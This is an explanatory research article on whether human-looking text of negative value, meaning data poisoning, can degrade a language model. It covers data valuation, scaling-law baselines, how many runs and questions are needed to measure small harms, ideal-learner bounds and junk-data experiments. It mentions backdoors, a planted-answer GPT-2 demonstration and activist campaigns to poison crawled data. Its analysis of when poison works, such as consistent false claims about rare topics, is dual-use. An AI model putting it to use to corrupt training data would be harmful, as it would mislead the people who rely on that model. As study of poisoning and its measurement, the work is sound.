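# Can human-looking text with negative informational value degrade a language model trained on it?

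## What does it mean for text to have negative value in training?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by collecting an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public web, and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that writing well. Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in such a collection to make the resulting model worse. One version uses text that looks as if a person wrote it but teaches the model nothing, or teaches it wrong things. Some people hope, and others fear, that enough of this text would make models generally less capable.

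### Training, loss and poison

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses text that nobody has labeled as true or false. Software splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

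Later stages of training start from an existing model. In continued pretraining, the developer resumes the same prediction exercise on new text, often from a specialized field. In fine-tuning, the developer uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that a later stage can dilute the effect of poison from an earlier one, so a result from one stage may not hold for the finished model.

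The usual measure is clean loss, which is the model's average error per token, in nats, on ordinary, unpoisoned text that it did not see in training. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, its error on that token is 0.69 nats; if the probability is one tenth, the error is 2.30 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

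The poison rate, ε, is the share of training tokens that are poisoned. To measure the poison's effect, an experimenter needs a matched baseline, a clean model with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule.

General degradation is a fall in performance on ordinary inputs. A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists clean performance among the measures of a successful attack, because a backdoored model should perform like the original on unpoisoned inputs to avoid suspicion. An attacker who wants a good backdoor therefore tries to avoid general degradation. The most widely repeated finding in this area concerns a backdoor. Hackaday's *It Only Takes A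 Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) reported it as showing that 250 crafted documents can compromise a model of any size.

### Where the idea came from

An early statement of this worry is *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, a personal essay written after Meta released its first LLaMA models in 2023. The essay points out that people can plant text in a training set without breaking into anything, because much of the data comes from sites where anyone can post. As a demonstration, the author fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, on 51,760 question-and-answer pairs plus 100 copies of a single planted pair, about 0.2% of the set. The model then recommended a fictional hacking app to a user who asked about a neighbour's wifi, and also to one who wanted a flight to New York. Ten copies did not reliably produce this behaviour.

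The New York answer is a damaged response to an ordinary input, so the demonstration did cause slight general degradation. But the model was tiny, the damage occurred during fine-tuning, and the author had full control of the data file, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens.

Some opponents of rapid AI development have since proposed publishing bad text to degrade models deliberately. They reason that a pause needs almost everyone to agree, whereas anyone can publish bad text alone. They expect scattered errors to matter little to a chatbot user but a great deal to an unsupervised agent that must complete a very long chain of steps. They also concede that nobody could call off such a campaign, that it might make future systems harder to trust, and that developers could respond by cleaning their data or using older text. Poison Fountain, a project that Futurism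 covered, tries to get poisoned text into the web crawlers that companies use to collect training data. These plans rest on the assumption that training on the text would make a model worse than leaving it out.

### The value of a text

That assumption can be put exactly. Let $P(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on a set of texts $S$, for instance its clean loss with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. The value of a further text $t$ is the change when it joins the set:

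$$v(t) = P(S \cup \{t\}) - P(S)$$

Negative-value text is text for which this difference is below zero.

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, and, shortly afterwards, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, gave the notion an early formal treatment. The obvious method is to remove one item, retrain and look at the difference. It goes wrong with duplicates. If a set holds two copies of a useful page, removing either one changes nothing, and both come out as worthless. Ghorbani and Zou instead average the item's contribution over all the smaller sets that it might have joined, a rule from game theory called the Shapley value:

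$$\phi_i = C \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{P(S \cup \{i\}) - P(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $D$ is the full set of $n$ items, $|S|$ is the number of items in the smaller set, and $C$ is a constant. The division gives each set size the same total weight.

Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of data depends on the rest of the data, the learning algorithm and the performance measure. Changing any of these can flip the sign. When they valued medical records from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham records had clearly negative value. Nothing suggests that the records were false. They thought the most likely reason was that Nottingham's patients differed from the general population. Age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, did not separate the sick from the healthy there.

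The same text can have negative value for one model and positive value for another. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added web pages with their words shuffled to a fixed pool of web text. The added pages made a model with 15 million parameters worse. With long enough training, they improved a model with 330 million parameters, except when the largest amount was added.

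Computing Shapley values by retraining is infeasible for a language model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to estimate them during a single run. At each step, the method compares the direction in which a training text pushes the parameters with the direction that would lower the loss on a test text. The training text gets a positive score if the two directions agree and a negative score if they oppose each other, and its value is the sum of these scores over the run. When the test text was mathematical, general web pages helped for the first few steps, then hurt, then had little effect.

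Wang and colleagues also applied the method to about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection that its makers had already cleaned, using a small GPT-2. Around 16% of the texts had negative value. A new model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. If the removed texts had been of average length and merely worthless, leaving them out should have saved about 16% of the steps. The larger saving is a hint that they did harm, but only a weak one. The texts were scored against the Pile's own validation set, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the negative ones may simply have been unlike that set.

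### Four kinds of bad text

"Bad text" covers at least four things, and experiments on one of them are easily taken for evidence about another.

| Kind | Invented example | Does it look human? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless noise | "brell tovik samp urdle oosh", or "kettle the under Monday slowly a green" | No |
| Fluent but empty | "Choosing a kettle is an important decision. There are many kettles, and the right one depends on what you want from a kettle." | Yes |
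| Fluent but false | "At sea level water boils at 62 °C, so a kettle switches off long before the water can scald." | Yes |
| Optimised to harm learning | "The kettle, whose seven had boiled the treaty, therefore pours northward of itself." | Only if its maker also demands fluency |

Text is optimised if someone, usually with a program, selected it for its effect on a model's training rather than for its meaning. The example of optimised text shows only roughly what such text might look like.

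None of the four is worthless by definition. A model can still learn from shuffled pages which words tend to occur together. Mohri and colleagues note that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Empty prose is grammatical English, so it has some value for a model that is still learning English but very little after that. The false sentence about kettles has correct spelling and syntax, and it rightly connects kettles with water and scalding, but one number is wrong. A model could learn the wrong number and still improve on average, so the choice of test matters a great deal for false text. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it read this often enough, though they did not run the experiment.

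The original question is about human-looking text, so it concerns the two middle rows and perhaps some of the last. Noise is the easiest kind to produce for experiments, but findings about it are only indirectly relevant.

### Added to clean text, or put in its place

Suppose an experimenter has 100 billion clean tokens. If they add 10 billion poisoned tokens and train on all 110 billion, the model still trains on all the useful text. If they instead replace 10 billion of the clean tokens with poisoned ones, the model would do worse even if the replacements were blank, because it trains on less useful text. This part of the harm is displacement, and only harm beyond it shows that the poisoned text has negative value.

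Adding junk to the training data is easy to confuse with replacing clean text. If the number of training steps stays the same, each batch holds fewer clean tokens, so the added junk does replace clean text. Mohri and colleagues avoid this by varying model size and training length, then comparing the best loss each collection can yield, regardless of the compute required. This tests the contents of a collection separately from the limits of a compute budget. When a company's budget is fixed, junk takes the place of clean text in training, and the same junk may well be harmful.

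For the replacement design, the right control is a model trained on only the remaining 90 billion clean tokens. If the poisoned model is worse than this control, the poison has negative value. If it falls between the control and the matched baseline, the poison was less useful than the clean text it replaced but still improved the model.

The control needs its own learning-rate schedule, which sets how the parameter updates shrink during training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a schedule more than 25% too long for the run noticeably worsens the model. If an experimenter keeps the full-length schedule and stops the clean run when it has seen as many clean tokens as the poisoned run, the schedule is more than 25% too long once ε exceeds 20%. The control then performs worse than it should, which makes the poisoned text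 seem less harmful than it is.

### The displacement baseline

Few experimenters train the extra control, but a formula gives a fair estimate of what it would show. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to their losses. It goes by the name of the Chinchilla law, after the model that they built to test their conclusions:

$$L = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} + 1.69$$

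$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The first term is the penalty for a finite model and the second the penalty for finite training. (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, print the formula with minus signs in the exponents, a slip that would make loss rise with size.)

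Text of zero value leaves $N$ alone and reduces the useful tokens from $D$ to $(1-\varepsilon)D$. The cost of displacement is therefore

$$\Delta L = \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}\left[(1-\varepsilon)^{-0.28} - 1\right]$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the three terms are 0.18, 0.31 and 1.69, which add up to a loss of about 2.18 nats, or a perplexity of 8.88. Replacing 1% of the tokens with worthless text adds about 0.0009 nats to the loss. Replacing 10% adds about 0.009 nats and raises perplexity to 8.96. These figures and those in the table below are calculated from the formulas and are not published measurements.

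The constants are open to some doubt. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points and found that the published exponents were rounded too coarsely and that the fitting program had stopped too soon. Their fit has a data term of 2085.43/D^0.3658.

| Added loss in nats, by share replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law as printed | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 0.067 |
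| Same law, unrounded constants | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.060 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.0006 | 0.007 | 0.050 |

The choice of version changes the answer by about a third at most, which is tolerable for a baseline. Training length matters more. The example uses 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often go far beyond this ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run. With ten times the tokens, 10% replacement raises the loss by about 0.005 nats under the printed law, roughly half as much as in the example. A developer with clean text to spare could also offset this increase by training about 11% longer.

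All this assumes that worthless tokens only take up room. Subramanyam and colleagues measure a dirty collection by how many clean tokens it is worth, which is a convenient way to describe poison that does more. Under pure displacement, a collection with 10% poison is worth 90% of its size. They also give a standard result for the much simpler task of sorting items into two classes, where flipping a random 10% of the labels leaves the data worth only 64% of its size, because wrong labels do more damage than missing ones. Web text is unlikely to follow that rule exactly, but as an illustration of negative value on that scale, putting 64% into the printed Chinchilla law raises the predicted loss by about 0.04 nats, compared with 0.009 from displacement alone.

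## How small a loss of performance can be measured?

The harm from poisoned text is measurable only if the performance gap between the poisoned model and its matched baseline is larger than the gaps that arise by chance among clean models. Training is partly random. A number called the random seed determines the parameters' starting values and often the order of the training texts, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models. The harm to be detected may be very small. In the 7-billion-parameter example, displacement alone raises the loss by about 0.009 nats at a poison rate of 10% and 0.0009 nats at 1%.

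### Clean loss

Clean loss can reveal very small changes, partly because every held-out token supplies a measurement. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) used a held-out set of about 838 million tokens. With that much text, the choice of test passages hardly affects the measured loss, and most of the remaining noise comes from the training runs.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that noise for 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on three separately drawn samples of 1 billion tokens. The standard deviation of their final losses (roughly the typical distance from the average) was between 0.0002 and 0.0032 nats, depending on the training settings.

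A standard formula turns such a figure into a number of runs:

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clean runs, and also the number of poisoned runs, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\delta$ is the true difference. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the largest $\sigma$, 0.0032, two runs on each side are enough to detect a difference of 0.009 nats, but detecting a difference of 0.0009 would take about 200. At the setting that gave the lowest loss, $\sigma$ was 0.00075, and 11 runs on each side would detect the smaller difference. These counts are rough, because each estimate of $\sigma$ comes from only three runs and the formula underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is very small. They suggest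 that a small experiment could easily detect the increase in loss from replacing 10% of the useful text with worthless text, but could barely detect the increase from replacing 1%.

Loss sometimes jumps suddenly during training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports very little variation in loss between five seeds of a 111-million-parameter model, except at the highest learning rates, where the loss sometimes jumped and did not fully recover. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. At the largest size, 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had such jumps in loss. An experimenter with a single poisoned run might easily mistake such a jump for an effect of the poison.

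### Benchmark accuracy

Users care whether a model's answers are right, and loss is an imperfect guide to that. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared eight random seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is calculated from loss, was fairly stable across seeds, while accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly. But perplexity alone is an unreliable sign of capability, according to the paper, so a study of poisoning needs to measure both perplexity and accuracy.

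In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting parameters. The table gives the spread of the final scores, and its last two columns are calculated from that spread. A gap between two single runs exceeds seed noise only if it is larger than 2.77 standard deviations, a threshold that *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies to speech models.

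| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Gap needed between two single runs (points) | Runs on each side to detect a one-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.39 | 1.1 | 3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 12 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.75 | 4.8 | 49 |
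| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.04 | 5.7 | 66 |

Changing the order of the data as well may widen the spread. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, varied both and found standard deviations of up to 2 points at 1 billion parameters. Scores also vary within a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested a 1-billion-parameter model at its last 30 checkpoints, the copies saved during training, and found that its ARC-Challenge accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points.

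Noise can be even larger in fine-tuning and in tests where the model writes out its answers. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated the same models 20 times, varying only the randomness in how they chose their words. On small mathematics tests, where one question is worth about 3 points, the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

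A benchmark can also be too hard to show any damage. The models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 25.9% on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question. Guessing would score about 25%, so poisoned training text could not lower the result much. When the models completed the text of the answer instead of picking a letter, the average rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.49 to 0.12 points.

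The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer is a useful measure halfway between loss and accuracy. It can fall well before the model starts to prefer a wrong answer. Heineman and colleagues compared the spread of scores among models trained on different text collections with the noise within a run. For MBPP, a programming benchmark, the ratio of spread to noise rose from 2.0 with ordinary scoring to 41.8 with a score computed from the probability of the correct answer. For PIQA, it rose only from 4.2 to 8.8.

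### A one-point drop on a 1,000-question test

Suppose that a clean model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error of its accuracy, by the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for right-or-wrong questions, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145$$

or 1.45 percentage points. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would typically shift the score by about that much, and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. If the poisoned model answered a different 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 2 points, twice the size of the drop in question.

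Giving both models the same questions makes a small loss easier to detect, because the experimenter can ignore the questions on which they agree. If the poisoned model fails 105 questions that the clean one answered correctly, and correctly answers 95 that the clean one missed, the net loss is 10 questions, or one point on a 1,000-question test. Chance alone would produce a net change of about 14 questions either way (the square root of 200), so this result is no evidence of harm. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a one-point drop would take about 8,700. It would take more if the questions came in groups, such as several about one passage. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard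 error.

Adding questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. Of the benchmarks in the table, ARC-Challenge is closest to 1,000 questions, and with its spread of 0.87 points between runs, detecting a one-point drop would take 12 clean and 12 poisoned runs. If the spread were 2 points, the upper figure from Magnusson and colleagues, it would take 63 of each. Those runs would establish a drop only on these particular questions. A claim about school science in general would still need the larger test, because adding runs does not correct for a narrow choice of questions.

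### What a sound test looks like

Most pretraining experiments have far fewer runs than this, because each run is expensive. Experimenters can detect smaller differences with few runs by pairing each poisoned run with a clean one that has the same seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used this kind of pairing to test whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from a short first phase of training on artificial symbol sequences. Without that phase, the average benchmark scores for three seeds were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The gains from adding it, measured between runs with the same seed, varied less, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

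A few training runs with different seeds are enough to detect a large effect. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web pages by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on each version. Every model trained on one version scored higher than every model trained on the other, and the average gap was about three times the standard deviation between runs. A claim of general degradation should come with this sort of evidence.

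The runs should also cover several poison rates. Harm that grows steadily from 1% to 5% to 20% is unlikely to be chance, whereas a drop in performance at 1% that disappears at 5% is probably noise. At each rate, the experimenter needs separate addition and replacement runs, plus the control trained on only the remaining clean text.

Results from one model size do not always carry over to another. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, shuffled web pages hurt a small model but helped a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 text collections. Results at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, correctly predicted which of two collections would train the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Collections that differ only by a little poison may be harder to rank.

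An addition, a replacement and a control run at each of three poison rates, plus the full clean baseline, make ten configurations. With five seeds and two model sizes, that is 100 training runs. This is a lot for one paper but feasible at small scale, since Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, though they stopped many of the repeat runs early.

Researchers should then run general tests on every model, as well as tests on the subjects the poisoned text covers. Training on false statements about kettles, for example, is most likely to affect a model's answers to questions about kettles.

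### How studies mislead

General tests can miss serious damage, because rare knowledge has little effect on an average score. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern one rare disease, and poisoning cuts the model's correct answers on them from 7 to 3, the total score falls by 0.4 points, which few of the designs above would detect. Clean loss can miss such damage too. If the disease accounts for one held-out token in 10,000 and the loss on those tokens rises by one nat, the average rises by 0.0001, less than the smallest spread between runs reported above. Standard benchmarks did miss the harm in a medical poisoning experiment, discussed later with other false text.

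Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that clean models with different seeds agree less reliably on rare words and content words than on common and grammatical ones. Results on a specialised test of rare knowledge are therefore likely to vary more between runs, even without poison. Listing the questions that only the poisoned model gets wrong is not enough either, because a second clean model would also have its own list of errors. When Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models with different seeds, agreement reached only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

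A study with too few runs can also report no harm because it had little chance of finding any. If one clean and one poisoned model get the same ARC-Challenge score, the 95% interval still allows a true drop of up to 2.4 points. Evidence that the text is harmless requires an equivalence test, which is the subject of *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026). The experimenter chooses the smallest drop that would matter in advance, then checks whether the results rule out a drop that large.

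False alarms come mostly from running many tests and reporting the worst one. Suppose a model trained on harmless text is tested on 30 independent benchmarks, and each has a 5% probability of showing an apparently significant drop by chance. The probability of at least one such drop is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Real benchmarks overlap, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Chance can even determine the direction of an effect. In the experiments with artificial symbol sequences, the effect on BLiMP, a grammar test, ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed. *evalci* (2026) re-examined a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. An experimenter can avoid such false alarms by choosing the main measure beforehand or by demanding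 much stronger evidence from any single benchmark.

### The missing clean twin

Someone who wants to know whether poisoned text has damaged a commercial model cannot use any of these designs. They would need a matched baseline, which is the same model trained without the poisoned text, and nobody has one. Comparing the model with its predecessor or a competitor's model is a poor substitute. Magnusson and colleagues built their own collection of models because existing ones differ in data, training method and design at once. If a new version gains five points from better methods and loses one to poisoned text, outsiders see a gain of four and have no reason to suspect a loss.

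Outsiders also often cannot compute clean loss, the most sensitive measure. They need the probability that the model gave to every actual next token, which many commercial services do not provide, and text that they know was absent from the training data. They usually have only benchmark accuracy from a single training run.

The developer is better placed but also seldom has a second full-size model, trained without the suspect source, for comparison. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a public family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, estimated that training with 25 random seeds would cost about 10 million dollars in computing, and used one training run per model instead. A developer can train pairs of small models with and without the suspect source, but the result may not hold at full size.

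A distinctive false claim is easier to detect than a small loss of performance. If a model repeats an invented fact that appears only in planted text, that is good evidence that it learned from the text, even without a twin model for comparison. However, this does not show that the model has become worse at anything else.

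## Why would such text do harm, and why might a model absorb it?

Bad text can harm a model by offering a wrong continuation for words the model will see again, by taking up capacity that could store useful facts, and by pulling the parameters away from their best values during training. To illustrate the first, suppose most pages continue "At sea level water boils at" with "100 °C", and a few poisoned ones continue with "62 °C". The probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the model assigns to 62 comes out of the probability for 100. The split depends on how often each version occurs and on whether earlier text indicates which one is coming.

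### What an ideal learner would do

We can work out the split exactly for a learner with unlimited data and capacity, which would learn precisely how often every possible text occurs. The derivation is our own and needs only elementary probability. It assumes that documents are independent draws.

Let $P(d)$ be the probability that a clean document reads $d$, and $Q(d)$ the probability that a poisoned document does. If a share ε of the documents is poisoned, the collection as a whole follows the mixture

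$$M(d) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(d) + \varepsilon\,Q(d)$$

(Here ε counts documents. It equals the share of tokens if clean and poisoned documents have the same average length.) No learner can reach a lower average loss on this collection than one that predicts with $M$. A learner trained on clean text alone would predict with $P$. Since $\varepsilon Q(d)$ is never negative, $M(d)$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)P(d)$, and taking logarithms gives

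$$-\ln M(d) \;\le\; -\ln P(d) - \ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

The left side is the loss on a clean document after training on the mixture. Over the whole document, however long, it exceeds the clean learner's loss by at most $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.01 nats when 1% of the documents are poisoned.

| Share poisoned | Most that a clean document can lose (nats) | The same per token, for a 1,000-token document | Displacement alone, per token |
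|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0007 | 0.067 |

The last column repeats the earlier estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters and is about a hundred times larger than the previous column. The poison would barely change an ideal learner's average loss. If poisoned text causes serious general degradation, the cause must be a constraint that the ideal learner doesn't have, such as limited storage or training.

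The same mixture gives the learner's predictions word by word. After a prefix $x$, meaning the part of the document so far, the ideal prediction is a weighted average of the next-token probabilities in clean text and in poisoned text. The weight on the poisoned text is

$$w(x) = \frac{\varepsilon\,Q(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P(x) + \varepsilon\,Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are now the probabilities that a clean or a poisoned document begins with $x$. Before the first word, $w$ equals ε. Every further word raises or lowers it, depending on whether that word is more typical of poisoned or of clean text.

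### Text that a model can tell apart

Small differences in wording add up quickly. Suppose that each token of a poisoned document is on average 0.1 nats easier to predict from the statistics of poisoned text than from those of clean text. Each token's probability then differs by about 10%, which a human reader may well overlook. After 100 tokens the difference is 10 nats, and the passage is about 22,000 times more probable under the statistics of poisoned text than under those of clean text. With ε at 1%, $w$ rises from 0.01 to more than 0.99. In a clean document with equally strong evidence the other way, $w$ falls almost to zero.

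The model therefore learns such poison as a separate kind of writing, as it would Finnish or legal contracts. It continues poisoned text with more text of the same kind, and continues everything else as before. Text that looks human to people can still be easy for a model to distinguish from ordinary writing.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, start from the same mixture but consider a model with limits. They assume that random tokens and real writing never share a prefix. Such a model can then fit the noise better only by fitting clean text slightly worse. Because noise is nearly unpredictable, the gain from fitting it is tiny. Below a certain share of noise, the worse fit to clean text outweighs that gain, so the best model for the mixture is also the best model for clean text. Ru and colleagues use this argument to explain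 why loss on clean text rose by far less than the share of noise in their experiments. They also predicted from it that noise drawn from a narrow range of tokens would raise this loss less than noise spread over the whole vocabulary, and found this in a further experiment. They think the argument also helps explain multilingual models, since text in one language is close to noise for another.

Mohri and colleagues found that their larger models handled random text surprisingly well, and they suggest that a larger model may be better at telling ordinary pages from junk. These results give little reason to expect the same robustness when poison closely resembles real writing, because the two then share many prefixes and the assumption of Ru and colleagues fails.

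### Text that a model cannot tell apart

In the kettle example, the words before the temperature are the same in true and false pages, so style gives no warning. The weight then depends only on how many documents of each sort contain those words. With a million true pages about boiling water and 10 false ones, $w$ is 0.00001. Suppose instead that the subject is the treatment of a rare disease, with 30 true documents and 10 false ones that open in the same way. Now

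$$w = \frac{10}{30 + 10} = 0.25$$

and the total size of the collection does not matter. (Backdoors exploit an extreme case of this scarcity, since clean text hardly ever contains the trigger.)

A weight of 0.25 raises the loss on the correct treatment by $-\ln 0.75$, or about 0.29 nats. In a collection of one million documents, of which 1% are poisoned, the 10 false documents also make the disease a more common subject than it is in clean text. The learner therefore gives a higher probability to opening words that introduce the disease, and the loss on those words falls by about 0.28 nats. The loss on the whole document rises by only 0.01 nats, which is within the limit. A user who asks about the disease supplies the opening words in the question, so they get the worse answer without the compensating gain. This is another reason why clean loss is a poor detector of false statements about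 rare subjects.

Even so, the true treatment remains the most probable answer. A chatbot that always gives the most probable answer would be right every time, but one that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities would be wrong a quarter of the time. The false answer would become the most probable only if the documents giving it outnumbered the true ones.

There is a tension here for anyone who hopes to damage a model with human-looking text. The exact extra loss of the ideal learner on a clean document $d$ is

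$$\ln\frac{1-w(d)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the poison is easy to recognise, $w(d)$ is close to zero for clean documents and the extra loss reaches its limit, which is tiny. The extra loss is zero if the poison matches real writing perfectly, since $w(d)$ then equals ε for every document and the poison is just more real writing, with the usual proportion of true statements. Misleading text has to differ from real writing somewhere, and each difference helps the learner recognise the text after it as poison. A difference that no earlier clue gives away, such as a wrong number in an otherwise ordinary sentence, can do noticeable harm only at that point, and only if true text on the matter is scarce.

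### How real models divide their probability

Real models roughly follow this arithmetic, with a partial exception for errors that have no pattern. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. In the main experiment, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. If a model only copied these frequencies, the correct solution would get 50% of the total probability assigned to it and all the false solutions that the error-generating program could have written.

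With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When a single false rule produced all the errors in problems of one type, the correct solution got 49%, which is no better than copying. When the models wrote their own answers, those trained with random errors solved 53% of the test problems, and those trained with the consistent false rule solved 36%. Krestnikov also found no preference for the truth after making a consistent substitution in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as "Japan" for every "France".

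In a further test, the choice of false answer depended on one digit in the problem, a pattern a model can learn. The correct answer's share then fell to 43–45% in models with 418 million parameters or more. The correct answer was still more probable than the false answer in the training text. Krestnikov could not determine whether the models had moved towards the false answers or had become less sure of the correct one.

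On the main set of problems, models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random. One false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem, did somewhat worse than the correct solution, and Krestnikov cannot explain why. An earlier version of the work claimed that models prefer truth because it is simpler to describe. Krestnikov withdrew that claim after better controls, so the reason for the preference is unknown.

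If the pattern holds for ordinary prose, a thousand unrelated mistakes about a subject would do less damage than the same mistake repeated a thousand times. Unrelated mistakes also split the probability that the model assigns to false answers. If the 10 false documents on the rare disease each named a different treatment, each false treatment would get 2.5% and the true one 75%.

### Limited capacity

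The ideal learner can store everything, but a real model has a fixed number of parameters. The best-known experiment on whether junk crowds out knowledge is in an earlier instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2024. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. Because the facts are random, the amount of information in them is known exactly. It is about 48 bits per person, not counting the name, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

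Without junk, GPT-2 models of up to half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training tokens junk biographies, drawn from a further 100 million invented people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The junk imitates web pages full of details that are useless to a model, such as product serial numbers.

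| Junk (seven eighths of tokens) | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored, compared with 100 appearances and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | about 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | about 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | about 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 77% |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people, with a label on the useful text | 100 | about 50% |
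| 100 million people, with a label on the useful text | 300 | 100% |

In the first row, Allen-Zhu and Li made the training eight times longer, so every useful fact appeared as often as it would have without junk. Displacement therefore doesn't explain the twentyfold loss. By this measure the junk had negative value, since the model would have stored more knowledge without it. They also tried several learning rates for the models trained with junk, to rule out poor settings as the cause.

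Ten times as many appearances recovered much of the loss, raising storage from 5% to 77% of the comparison figure. But a model trained without junk stores about twice the comparison figure after the same 1,000 appearances, or about 2.6 times as much as the model trained with junk.

The amount of new information in the junk seems to matter more than its share of the tokens. The facts about 1,000 people come to fewer than 50,000 bits, which a model can soon store and then predict with almost no error. The facts about 100 million people come to nearly 5 billion bits, several times what even the largest of these models can hold. But the useful and random biographies also shared sentence patterns and kinds of names. A model could pick out a useful biography only by recognising the person, so it had to have learned some of the useful text already.

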